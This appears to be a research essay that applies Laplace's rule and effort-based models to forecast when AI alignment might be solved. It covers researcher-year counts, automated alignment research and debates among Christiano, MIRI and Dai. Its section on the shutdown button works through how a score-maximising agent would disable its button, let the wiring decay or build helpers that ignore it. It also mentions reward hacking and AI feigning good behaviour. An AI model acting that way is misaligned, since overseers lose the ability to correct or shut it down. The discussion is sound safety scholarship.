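Now that AI can also solve open problems, a problem no longer has a single difficulty. People's long failure to solve a problem is evidence of how much human work it needs. A forecaster must now also estimate how much machine work it needs, and the ratio between the two varies from problem to problem. In early 2025 four mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the four, Javier Gómez-Serrano,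 estimated that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of the results, while the team took a day or two. That ratio doesn't apply to the eight problems where the system fell short.

A problem's difficulty for people is probably related to its difficulty for AI, since a proof that needs thousands of steps is more work for either. Its past may therefore help a forecaster estimate how long AI will take to solve it. But a problem that people missed because it required knowledge of two distant fields may be much easier for a system trained on both. A forecaster can sometimes recognize such a problem from the history of attempts, but not from the number of years it has stayed unsolved.

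### Failures that nobody announced

Tao warned in Quanta Magazine's account of the AI revolution that the systems were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The systems are good at searching long lists for easy problems, and a reader who sees only the solved ones can't tell whether a system solved half of the list or one problem in a thousand.

This was a particular difficulty with announcements from AI companies. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of results. Each was on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave a cost of less than $2,000 for each result, but didn't say how many problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. Brown did say that the company had tried other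 major problems without success. Because OpenAI chose the ten problems partly for how long they had been stuck, the results can't show how often a system solves old problems compared with newer ones.

For the same reason, it would be wrong to give each of the four famous problems a 1% chance of being solved in 2026 and multiply those chances. The tiny product would be the probability that four problems chosen beforehand were all solved independently. These four were chosen afterwards from hundreds of well-known conjectures, and closely related systems solved them, with Alpöge and Claude models accounting for two.

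Adding up the problems' ages is no better. In *167 Years, Then a Week*, Herbst (2026) writes of "twenty-six thousand years of waiting" that AI answered or claimed to answer in nineteen months. That total counts the year 1990 once for every problem open that year, whether or not anyone was working on that problem.

OpenAI's October release is much more informative than the August selection because it draws on 4,000 attempts. But it contains no result for about nine in ten of those problems, and for most open problems there is no public record of whether any AI system has tried them. Willison (2026) quotes Tao describing good open problems as a resource that people are now mining and cannot renew. As the accessible problems are solved, the rest will increasingly be a mix of problems that AI has failed to solve and problems that nobody has thought to give it. The age of a problem still open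 in December 2026 doesn't show which group it belongs to.

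## What do the rules give when applied to alignment?

Someone who knows only how long alignment has been open, or how much work people have put into it, can apply the same formulas used for conjectures. Depending on the inputs, the formulas give a chance of a solution in the next five years anywhere from about 3% to almost 90%. None of these figures is a forecast, because Cotton-Barratt's effort model starts from the assumption that "we understand essentially nothing about" the problem, and Laplace's rule rests on much the same assumption. Anyone who knows something about alignment should expect a careful estimate to differ. The calculations can still show which inputs matter, if we assume for now that alignment is one problem and that people would recognise a solution.

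### Three starting dates

The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which Sevilla and Erdil recommend, takes only the problem's age as input. P versus NP had two possible dates from which to count its age, Gödel's letter and Cook's precise statement, and alignment has at least three.

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that if people set a machine to work and can't interfere with it effectively, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". This is recognisably the modern alignment problem, so 1960 is the right start date if a problem's age is counted from when the question was posed. But that date makes each of the next forty years count as a failed trial, even though hardly anyone worked on the problem during them.

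Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a book-length attempt to design an AI system with benevolent goals, written at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Someone who counts a year as a trial only if somebody worked on the problem that year could start counting from 2001.

The third candidate is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It describes five problems that researchers could study by experimenting on existing machine learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Someone who thinks earlier researchers had no real systems to test their ideas on could reasonably count from 2016.

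The table gives the chance of a solution in the five years from December 2026. The last two columns use less optimistic priors from earlier in the report.

| Starting point | Years open | Time-invariant rule | Half a virtual success | 99 virtual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener's warning, 1960 | 66 | 7% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Yudkowsky's work, 2001 | 25 | 17% | 9% | 3.9% |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | 10 | 33% | 18% | 4.4% |

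The time-invariant rule gives an even chance of a solution by 2092, 2051 or 2036, depending on the start date used. The result is much more sensitive to changes in a recent start date than in an early one. Moving the start from 1960 back to 1950 lowers the chance of a solution within five years only from 7% to 6%, but moving it from 2016 to 2021, when Anthropic and several other organisations that work on AI safety began, raises that chance from 33% to 50%.

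It is hard to see what the average of the three answers, 19%, would mean. Averaging makes sense when people are unsure of a fact, such as the year someone wrote an undated letter. Here everyone can agree on all three dates and still disagree about which event to count from.

The date matters much less to anyone who already expects such problems to take a long time. With 99 virtual failures, the choice between 1960 and 2016 changes the answer by only one and a half percentage points. The 33% is also the least reliable figure in the table, because it is based on the shortest record.

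### How many people have worked on it

Counting work instead of years should make the choice of date less important, since few people worked on alignment before 2015. But it requires a count of researchers, and the published estimates are rough. These are for people working full time, or the equivalent, on technical AI safety, which leaves out policy and advocacy:

| Year | Estimated number of people |
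|---|---|
| 2015 | 30 at most, by one researcher's recollection, or about 50 |
| 2017 | about 30 |
| 2020 | about 50 |
| 2021 | fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | from about 100 to 300 |
| 2025 | about 620 |

The field probably didn't triple between 2021 and 2022. The figure of 300 comes from someone who listed organisations and added a large group of independent researchers, while several of the lower figures were quick guesses.

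The 2025 figure comes from a similar list of 68 active organisations, with staff numbers estimated from their websites, publications and LinkedIn. It has errors in both directions. One organisation appears twice, while Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 people, though a researcher there put the number at about 18. The list also omits most academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and many Chinese groups. One reader noticed that each new version of the count had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the current figure might be 50–100% too low.

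The same count found that the number of technical researchers had grown by 21% a year. If that growth continued, there are about 750 in 2026. The growth rate is uncertain too, because the count used each organisation's 2025 staff number for every year since its founding. For example, this method gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, which is certainly too many.

To get a total, we can assume an average number of researchers for each period and multiply it by the period's length. The low column uses the more cautious estimates. In the high column, we assume the recent counts missed half the people.

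| Period | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 5 people, 70 researcher-years | 10 people, 140 | 20 people, 280 |
| 2015–2019 | 30 people, 150 | 40 people, 200 | 100 people, 500 |
| 2020–2021 | 50 people, 100 | 100 people, 200 | 250 people, 500 |
| 2022–2024 | 200 people, 600 | 400 people, 1,200 | 800 people, 2,400 |
| 2025–2026 | 600 people, 1,200 | 700 people, 1,400 | 1,400 people, 2,800 |
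| **Total** | **2,120** | **3,140** | **6,480** |

The first row is a guess, based on MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each having had around ten people at most, as there are no dated estimates for it. It hardly affects the result, because 83% of all the work in the middle column took place in the last five years. Starting in 2015 instead of 2001 would remove only 4% of the work, and starting from Wiener's date would add almost none.

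### The effort rule, applied twice

After z researcher-years without success, the Pareto rule with exponent 1 gives a chance of e/(z+e) that the next e researcher-years will solve the problem. Taking z as 3,140 for alignment, and e as 3,750 (five more years at 750 researcher-years each), the chance is 54%.

Much of that work aimed to make current systems safer, for instance by training chatbots to refuse harmful requests or testing how easily users can get round the refusals. If alignment means controlling systems more capable than people, only some of that work counts, and it is hard to tell how much. On the 2025 list, about 17 people, or 3% of the total, were in groups working on theory, value learning or the foundations of intelligent agents. The share rises to 16% if we add everyone listed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where some teams study how people could supervise systems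 smarter than themselves.

The narrower count below assumes that 10% of the work since 2022 qualifies. The share was higher before then, because early researchers had no capable systems to study and thought mainly about hypothetical ones. Including all the work up to 2014, half of it from 2015 to 2019 and a quarter of it in 2020 and 2021 brings the total to about 550 researcher-years.

| Step | All technical safety work | Only work on systems more capable than people |
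|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years so far | 3,140 | 550 |
| Researcher-years in 2026 | 750 | 75 |
| Next five years at the same pace | 3,750 | 375 |
| **Chance of a solution by then** | **54%** | **41%** |
| Next five years with 21% annual growth | 6,890 | 690 |
| **Chance of a solution by then** | **69%** | **56%** |

Both counts give more than the 33% from the most recent starting date, because the work so far would take only 4.2 years at the 2026 pace if all technical safety work is included, and 7.3 years on the narrower count. Under the rule, the broader count makes alignment equivalent to a conjecture posed in the autumn of 2022.

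The narrower count includes less failed work, so the rule gives the next researcher-year a higher chance, about 1 in 550 instead of 1 in 3,140. The overall chance is still lower because people are doing only a tenth as much of this work, and a larger part of the total dates from years when the field was small. If the true share since 2022 was 3%, the chance at the current pace would fall to 23%, and if it was 16%, the chance would rise to 46%.

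Miscounting the researchers makes less difference, because an error that doubles the past count usually doubles the present one as well. With the low total and 600 people now, counting all technical work gives 59%. With the high total and 1,500 people now, it gives 54%, the same as the middle count.

The exponent matters far more. These are the chances of a solution within five years at the current pace, using the other beliefs about difficulty that came up earlier:

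| Belief about difficulty | All technical safety work | Only work on systems more capable than people |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 54% | 41% |
| Pareto, exponent 1/2 | 32% | 23% |
| Box with an upper limit 100 times the effort so far | 17% | 11% |
| Davidson's central prior for AGI, with failures since 2015 | 5% | 4% |

Davidson's prior is a considered view about a large and ill-defined research goal, though nobody has shown that it suits alignment. With the same historical record, it reduces the answer by a factor of ten. Most of the 54% therefore comes from assuming that difficulty follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.

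Cotton-Barratt had already applied his model to AI safety a decade earlier, to compare kinds of work instead of predicting a date. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he asked whether researchers should prepare for human-level AI arriving within 20 years or in the five decades after that. He thought the later period much more likely. But if each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, an extra year of work raises the chance of success more on the problem that will receive less work in total. In five estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the later scenario would receive between 1.4 and 30 times as much total work as the earlier one, with a median of 10. Using the median estimates, extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

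The answer changed when he assumed that work attracts more work, so that raising today's total by 1% raises all future totals by 1%. Work on the later scenario was then about 50% more valuable. He thought both versions were extreme and the truth lay between them.

He also measured effort in "relevance-adjusted" researcher-years, because work done long before anyone knows what the systems will look like may be less useful. Suppose that work before 2020 on systems more capable than people was worth a quarter as much as work today, because nobody then knew that such systems might develop from language models. This discount makes alignment look easier, because it lowers the narrower total from 550 to 370 researcher-years and raises the five-year chance from 41% to 50%.

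### A mathematical proof and a moon landing

About a hundred mathematicians, working mostly between 1955 and 1983, contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. If all of them had worked on it full time for those 28 years, the total would be 2,800 researcher-years. Most contributed for only part of that time and had other work, so the true figure was probably well under half that. On the middle count, technical AI safety has already received more work than the classification, which is one of the largest collaborative proofs in mathematics.

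The Apollo programme employed roughly 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s. At that size, it used as much labour in three days as technical AI safety has had since 2001. Most of those people were building and testing equipment, so the comparison overstates how much research Apollo did, but even a hundredth of them would have matched the AI safety total in less than ten months.

Alignment has therefore received a lot of work compared with a theorem, but very little compared with a large engineering project. Neither comparison shows how much work it needs, but they help in judging whether 314,000 researcher-years is too high an upper limit for the box distribution in the table above. Apollo used that much labour in under a year, so someone who thinks alignment might be a project on that scale has no reason to set the limit lower.

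### When AI systems do the research

The count of 750 leaves out AI systems, which now do some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how much. In mid-August, the company's coding agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was below the human total. The measurement covers the whole research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure, and has no separate figure for alignment.

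Suppose that all 750 safety researchers had used agents at the same rate as OpenAI's staff throughout 2026. That would add roughly 1,100 agent-years to the past total and 2,325 a year to the future pace. The effect on the exponent-1 rule depends on how much an agent's workday is worth compared with a researcher's:

| Value of an agent's workday | Researcher-years so far | Next five years at the same pace | Chance of a solution by then |
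|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,140 | 3,750 | 54% |
| A tenth of a researcher's | 3,250 | 4,910 | 60% |
| Half a researcher's | 3,690 | 9,560 | 72% |
| The same as a researcher's | 4,240 | 15,380 | 78% |

AI labour raises the chance because nearly all of it is still to come. If the ratio of agents to people also rose tenfold, to 31, and each agent did as much work in a day as a researcher, the last figure would be 97%.

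A staff poll also suggests a large effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026, 130 people from the company's research teams estimated how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. This doesn't confirm OpenAI's ratio, even though one human workday plus 3.1 agent workdays makes 4.1, because Anthropic's staff estimated output and OpenAI measured running time. The two figures would have to agree only if an hour of an agent's time were worth exactly an hour of a person's.

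It is often worth less. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful cases.

On some alignment problems, though, agents have done better than people. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise a system smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning existing methods. Nine copies of Claude reached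 0.97 in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

At 2,000 hours to the year, those 800 hours are 0.4 of a researcher-year, too little to noticeably change any of the totals above. An agent cost $22 an hour, or $44,000 for a full working year, so 3,140 agent-years would cost about $138 million. If an hour of an agent's work equalled an hour of a researcher's, spending that much would double the total technical safety work done so far, and the exponent-1 rule would give an even chance of solving alignment.

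One reason to distrust this conclusion is that agents tend to repeat one another's work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared agents that each received a different starting direction with agents that received none. Those without directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own outputs, and made less progress. In a later experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Anthropic found that 98% of the methods agents proposed against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used the same published technique. As in Wu's model, spending a thousand hours on one approach tests much less than spreading them over many.

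The results also don't always carry over to larger systems. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods from April on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the score improved by half a point, which could be due to chance. The August experiment did better. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

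All these tasks had a score that agents could try to raise. Anthropic chose the April problem for that reason and cautions that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes experiments, conceptual research (which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for present AI. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, gives whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models as an example of a question that is hard to turn into a score.

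That question is central to the narrower count, so most AI labour probably belongs only in the broader one. An agent's workday might then count as much as a researcher's for safety work as a whole, which gives a chance of 78%. It might count for almost nothing in work on systems more capable than people, so the chance there would stay at 41%. Weak-to-strong supervision is an exception, because it is a measurable stand-in for that problem.

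Agents could still help with the harder questions by freeing people to work on them. Wen and colleagues argue that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer ones that need human judgment. If agents took over all the measurable work, and all 750 researchers moved to the problem of systems more capable than people, that problem would receive 3,750 researcher-years in five years instead of 375. The exponent-1 rule would then give an 87% chance of a solution, provided that ten times as many people could work on the problem usefully.

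## Is alignment a problem whose age can show how hard it is?

Those chances all depend on the assumptions that alignment is one problem, that people would recognise a solution, and that past work was a fair test of how hard it is. The same assumptions are close to true for P versus NP, but each is doubtful for alignment, though some of the doubts matter much more than others.

### What would count as a solution

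Mathematicians can check a proof and agree that a conjecture is settled, but there is no agreed test for whether alignment has been solved. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping for a solution to expecting a single paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". If that comparison is right, alignment's age is no evidence of its difficulty, because the problem would still be open no matter how well people had done.

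Even a small doubt of this kind greatly weakens the evidence that a problem's age gives about its difficulty. In the example of easy and hard problems, thirty years without a solution multiplied the odds on "hard" by 20. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people would never agree they had solved a problem, whatever they achieved. The same thirty years then multiply the odds by only 6, because an easy problem could also have stayed open through disagreement. If the chance is 50%, they multiply the odds by only 1.8.

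Some of the disagreement is about how much the problem includes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, said that he and MIRI would probably agree about which AI systems were aligned if they could see everything the systems would do. But MIRI also wanted to guarantee that nobody, including those systems, would ever create an unaligned successor. Christiano only wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built it, which people could achieve long before they met MIRI's standard.

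Christiano had also changed his mind about what alignment requires. He told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, that he had reasoned incorrectly about many things six years earlier. He used to think that an AI system had to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it might be enough for a system to respect their short-term preferences, so that they could still correct its course later. A count of failures since 2013 would therefore include failures at a task he no longer considered necessary.

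Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by stating a narrower problem with explicit conditions. The history of that problem is then nearly as easy to interpret as that of a mathematical conjecture, but solving it might do little for alignment as a whole.

### When the systems change

In the early 2000s, alignment researchers mostly reasoned about hypothetical agents that choose their actions to maximise an explicit goal. Companies now want to align language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. If the early work doesn't apply to these models, it was never an attempt at today's problem, so its failure isn't evidence of how hard that problem is.

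Christiano doubted that the change in AI systems matters so much. He told AI Impacts that different kinds of AI probably share many subproblems. He thought aligning expert systems, which follow handwritten rules, would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. If so, early failures to solve alignment would still be evidence that it is hard, though weaker evidence than recent failures.

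*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares alignment with past research and engineering. It reports that people who think alignment is as hard as P versus NP commonly believe that most current work won't help anyone control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that hardly anybody is pursuing the missing idea.

Pessimists who think most alignment research has missed the real problem may be right, but they can't then cite thousands of failed researcher-years as evidence that the problem is hard. If they are right, researchers have done very little work on the real problem, and the record of failure on it is short. Their pessimism has to rest on an argument about the problem itself.

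### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Nate Soares of MIRI made such an argument in 2022, which he calls the sharp left turn. He argued that at some point an AI system's capabilities will start to generalise much better than its alignment, and that this is likely to break many of the properties that had kept it aligned. He thought most research proposals neglected the problem.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is more hopeful because progress has been gradual. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes him: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Developers release one version after another, so they can correct mistakes instead of having to get everything right the first time.

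Laplace's original rule about sunrises supports Leike only if the next model is one more trial of the same kind, which Soares denies. If ten successive models have accepted correction, the rule gives a chance of 11/12 that the next one will. But suppose every model below some threshold of capability has a 95% chance of behaving well, whether Soares or Leike is right about what happens above it. Ten good results from such models are then equally likely on either view, so they don't change the odds between the two.

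Results from weaker systems are informative only where the two views make different predictions about those systems. In 2019 Christiano named some evidence that would change his mind, such as an AI behaving well just to win people's trust, or exploiting facts its overseers didn't know. People get such evidence by examining particular systems and can't infer it from how long the problem has been open.

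MIRI has also used evolution as a warning. Evolution selected people for having children, yet people have come to want many other things. Christiano replied that breeders deliberately aiming for a friendly animal slightly smarter than a human might well succeed, and that the animal could then help them breed the next one. MIRI doubted that the friendliness would survive a radical change in intelligence.

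*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* questions a different assumption, that a method of motivating a mind must be too complex for that mind to understand. Part of the evidence is that the author knows how hormones such as oxytocin reward family life and is happy to go along with them. This is thin evidence about superintelligence, and the author also admits to being only weakly aligned with evolutionary fitness, which those rewards evolved to promote.

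### Parts with different start dates

Alignment includes choosing what a system should aim for, making sure it keeps that aim in unfamiliar situations, supervising work that people can't check, and getting the system to accept correction. These became clear research problems at different times, so no single age fits them all. Other parts may not have a start date yet because almost nobody has noticed them. The computer engineer Wei Dai has discussed crucial issues of this kind, which Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* calls "illegible problems".

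How the parts combine matters more than how old they are. Suppose there are five, and people have an even chance of solving each within ten years, independently of the others. Their chance of success in that time is about 3% if they need all five solutions and about 97% if any one is enough.

Christiano's view in 2019 was closer to the second case. He listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm: there might be no serious problem, people might cope by trial and error, researchers might find a solution on paper, or companies might choose not to build dangerous systems. By his account, MIRI put more weight on how many extra steps a large and chaotic organisation would have to get right. He acknowledged that failures can occur together, since a society that is bad at research may also be bad at coordination.

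People have also divided their effort very unevenly. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai attributes part of this to the early influence of MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Dai's account, Yudkowsky treated metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, as solved, and the field came to see decision theory as its most important open question in philosophy. Dai disagreed somewhat but benefited, having already worked on decision theory.

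If one person's early opinions decided where much of the work went, the researcher-years overstate how widely the field has searched, as in Wu's model. One reader replied that a theory of agents has to cover values and decisions together, so work on one is also work on the other. That would make the search broader than it looks, but not by much, since both belong to a single approach.

### The shutdown button

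Corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to accept correction, is one part of alignment that researchers have stated precisely. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down safely when someone presses the button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted any new systems the agent builds to keep this behaviour.

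It is hard to satisfy these conditions together if the agent maximises a score. Let V_N be the score it expects from carrying on normally, V_S the score for shutting down, and p the chance that someone presses the button. The agent then expects

$$(1-p)\,V_N+p\,V_S$$

Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth nothing, and p is one half. The agent expects 5 points if it leaves the button alone. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 point by doing so, it expects 9, so it will disable it. Making shutdown worth 12 points gives the agent the opposite incentive, because it now expects 11 points from waiting and 12 from getting somebody to press the button.

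Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a repair called utility indifference, which pays the agent a compensation θ = V_N − V_S whenever someone presses the button. The expected score becomes

$$(1-p)\,V_N+p\,(V_S+\theta)=V_N$$

Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by influencing the button. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If maintaining the button's wiring lowers its score by a tenth of a point, the agent expects 9.9 points with the maintenance and 10 without, so it lets the wiring decay. For the same reason, it will build helper machines that ignore the button if doing so gives it a slightly higher score.

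When MIRI announced the paper in October 2014, the abstract said that no proposal had yet met all the conditions, leaving "this simple problem in corrigibility wide-open". Arbital's *Utility indifference* also lists the problem of switching goals at the press of a button as open, and calls it harder than it sounds.

Since then, a researcher has published what he considers a complete version of the indifference method, with proofs, and he regards it as a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. Other results are less encouraging. Some theorems show that agents whose preferences meet a few innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. Another result shows that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after someone has tampered with it, although checks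 over a limited number of steps remain feasible.

People disagree about whether anyone has solved even this small, precise problem. The original conditions were partly intuitive, and someone who drops or weakens one of them may propose a solution that others don't accept.

Nobody has counted the work done on the shutdown problem, but a rough upper limit can be estimated. If a quarter of the 17 or so people in theoretical groups on the 2025 list had worked on it full time for all twelve years, the total would be about 50 researcher-years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years for P versus NP. Twelve years without an accepted solution is therefore decent evidence that the shutdown problem takes more than a few months' work, but little evidence of anything beyond that.

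It is also unclear how much the formal shutdown problem matters for present systems. Developers train a language model to accept correction and then test whether it does, rather than giving it an explicit score for shutting down. This could work well even if the formal problem stays open, and solving that problem might not make any language model safer. The problem would matter more if training turned future systems into agents that pursue goals consistently enough to meet the theorems' conditions.

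### Why a clean problem might be easy

The shutdown problem is the kind of problem Christiano expected to be answered fairly soon. He told AI Impacts that, among algorithm problems chosen more or less at random, many are impossible, many of the possible ones take about a year of effort, and many of the rest take ten or a hundred. Possible problems that need a huge amount of work are rare, he argued, and rarer still when the problem is cleanly stated. "There aren't that many really hard theorems", he said. Bergal (2019) summarizes his view as saying that many such problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible.

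He gave no exact proportions, so the ones here are invented to illustrate what the view implies. Suppose that of 100 clean problems, 40 are impossible, 30 take one researcher-year on average, 20 take ten and 10 take a hundred. The table shows what someone should believe about a problem from this set that has been neither solved nor proved impossible.

| Work without a solution | About 1 researcher-year | About 10 | About 100 | Impossible |
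|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 researcher-year | 14% | 23% | 13% | 51% |
| 10 researcher-years | 0% | 13% | 16% | 71% |
| 100 researcher-years | 0% | 0% | 8% | 92% |

With these proportions, long failure mostly raises the probability that the problem is impossible as stated. That fits Christiano's remark that if alignment turns out to be really hard, the most likely reason is that every clean version of it is impossible. He didn't think this would be a disaster, because a method without a perfect guarantee might still work nearly all the time. If the shutdown problem is impossible as stated, researchers would have to drop one of its conditions and find out how much is lost in practice.

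The records of mathematical conjectures give his premise mixed support. The half-life of 117 years counts against it, but mathematicians solved the less famous problems in the Kourovka Notebook faster, which fits his view better. The comparison isn't quite fair to alignment, though, because researchers didn't pick their problems at random, and people soon stop counting whatever researchers solve quickly as part of the alignment problem.

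Christiano limited the argument himself by saying that messier problems are more likely to need a lot of separate work and less likely to be impossible. Alignment as a whole is messy, so his point about theorems applies at most to parts of it.

Christiano also infers "not much" about a problem's difficulty from a few failed attempts, since in his experience such problems are often solved after ten years of effort. That was reasonable in 2019, when the total was perhaps 350 researcher-years on the middle count. By the end of 2026 it was about 3,140, which is more than a few attempts. But he also spoke loosely of a thousand people working full time for twenty years to halve the risk. That would be 20,000 researcher-years, so by his rough figure the field had done less than a sixth of the work.

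### Difficulty and a deadline

MIRI is much more pessimistic, though mainly about whether a solution will come in time. MIRI (2024) thought it "very unlikely" that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI (2026) wrote in May that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. In a statement from late 2026 that Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, MIRI says it has been warning of this danger for over two decades.

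Someone can doubt that alignment will be solved before superhuman AI arrives without thinking the problem is extremely hard. Suppose one person expects alignment to take another 20 years on average and a second expects 200, each assuming a constant yearly chance of a solution. If superhuman AI is five years away, the chance of a solution by then is 22% on the first view and 2.5% on the second, so both people have reason to worry. If governments delayed superhuman AI until fifty years from now, those chances would rise to 92% and 22%. A long delay therefore helps most if alignment is only moderately hard, and people can support one without believing that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

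The two decades also measure how long MIRI has been giving warnings, not how long a large field has been trying and failing to solve the problem. Christiano once pressed MIRI's researchers on whether their idea of a deep core difficulty came from seeing many plausible solutions fail. By his account, they more or less said yes, and he objected that there had hardly been any candidate solutions. This is one side's report of an argument from before 2020, but the objection is good, because rejecting proposals on paper doesn't test a problem as well as trying them.

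Christiano might have been wrong to expect that a real difficulty would become easy to demonstrate. He told AI Impacts that if alignment is very hard, he expected researchers to learn why by trying the obvious approaches, and then to be able to convince others. MIRI's researchers thought the difficulty was already known, but most people in machine learning found their reasons hard to follow. A difficulty that experts can't explain to one another could be real, but how long they have argued about it doesn't show that it is.

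### Questions that philosophers have left open

Dai's pessimism depends more directly on the age of problems. Dai (2019) makes the general case in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that AI safety depends on hard philosophy. In a later comment, Dai argues that early AI safety researchers should have stressed that alignment's technical and philosophical problems may not be solvable in time without a long pause in AI development.

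One of Dai's examples is protecting people from AI systems that are very good at persuasion. That may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Dai thinks this could take "at least multiple decades", judging by fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

This is a fairly mild inference from a reference class. If modern metaethics began with G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* in 1903, its questions have been open for 123 years, and the time-invariant rule gives a 7.5% chance that philosophers will settle them in the next ten years.

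*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* adds that a good alignment researcher seems to need to understand values correctly, but that uncertainty is currently the most defensible position in metaethics. A reader of *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* thought alignment might be solvable in principle, but was 70% confident that AI companies are wrong to treat it purely as a machine learning problem.

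The record of philosophy is hard to interpret, however. One commenter on Dai's post argued that earlier philosophers lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now makes some of their problems tractable. Another thought that this approach would strip the questions of everything people care about, and that the hard ones in ethics have no answers at all: "Reality does not owe you a system of values". Past failures are weak evidence about future work if the first commenter is right, but if the second is right, they will continue forever, and any plan that requires a correct system of ethics will fail.

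The most useful reply is that people may not need the answers first. Christiano changed his mind in this way between 2013 and 2019. An AI system that lets people correct it would let them keep arguing about ethics for as long as they like. Dai is sceptical, because people could make irreversible mistakes before the questions are settled, and a persuasive AI could influence the argument. But this replaces a question about metaethics with one about which decisions people can postpone, and the 123-year age of metaethics is a poor guide to that.

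### Theorems, steam engines and the moon

According to Cotton-Barratt, engineering mostly repeats known tasks, so past cases show how the cost grows, but a research question often has no good reference class. Alignment has parts of both kinds. Bergal similarly considers her conjecture data informative about open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble problems in mathematics.

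Anthropic has avoided choosing one comparison. Chris Olah, a researcher there, drew a scale of difficulty with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. He treats alignment's difficulty as a probability distribution over this scale. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put numbers on the labels, using AI models to make rough estimates of the work involved. For steam engines, it counts only safety work from about 1700 to 1900.

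The table shows how long alignment would take if it needed as many researcher-years in total as each of these, starting from 3,140 so far and 750 a year now.

| Alignment needs as much work as | Total in person-years | Further wait at the 2026 pace | Further wait with 21% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, without boiler inspectors | 2,600–9,500 | 0–8 years | 0–5 years |
| Steam-engine safety, with inspectors | 15,000–30,000 | 16–36 years | 7–10 years |
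| P versus NP (a guess, since it is unsolved) | 6,000–60,000 | 4–76 years | 3–14 years |
| Apollo and the rocketry before it | 3.3–3.7 million | 4,400–4,900 years | 35 years |

Depending on the choice of label, the wait at today's pace ranges from nothing to thousands of years. A small decision about what to count under a label can matter as much as the choice of label. For example, boiler inspectors did most of the work on steam-engine safety. If the corresponding job for AI is testing each new model, it may never end, and it isn't clear that it should count as part of the work needed for a solution.

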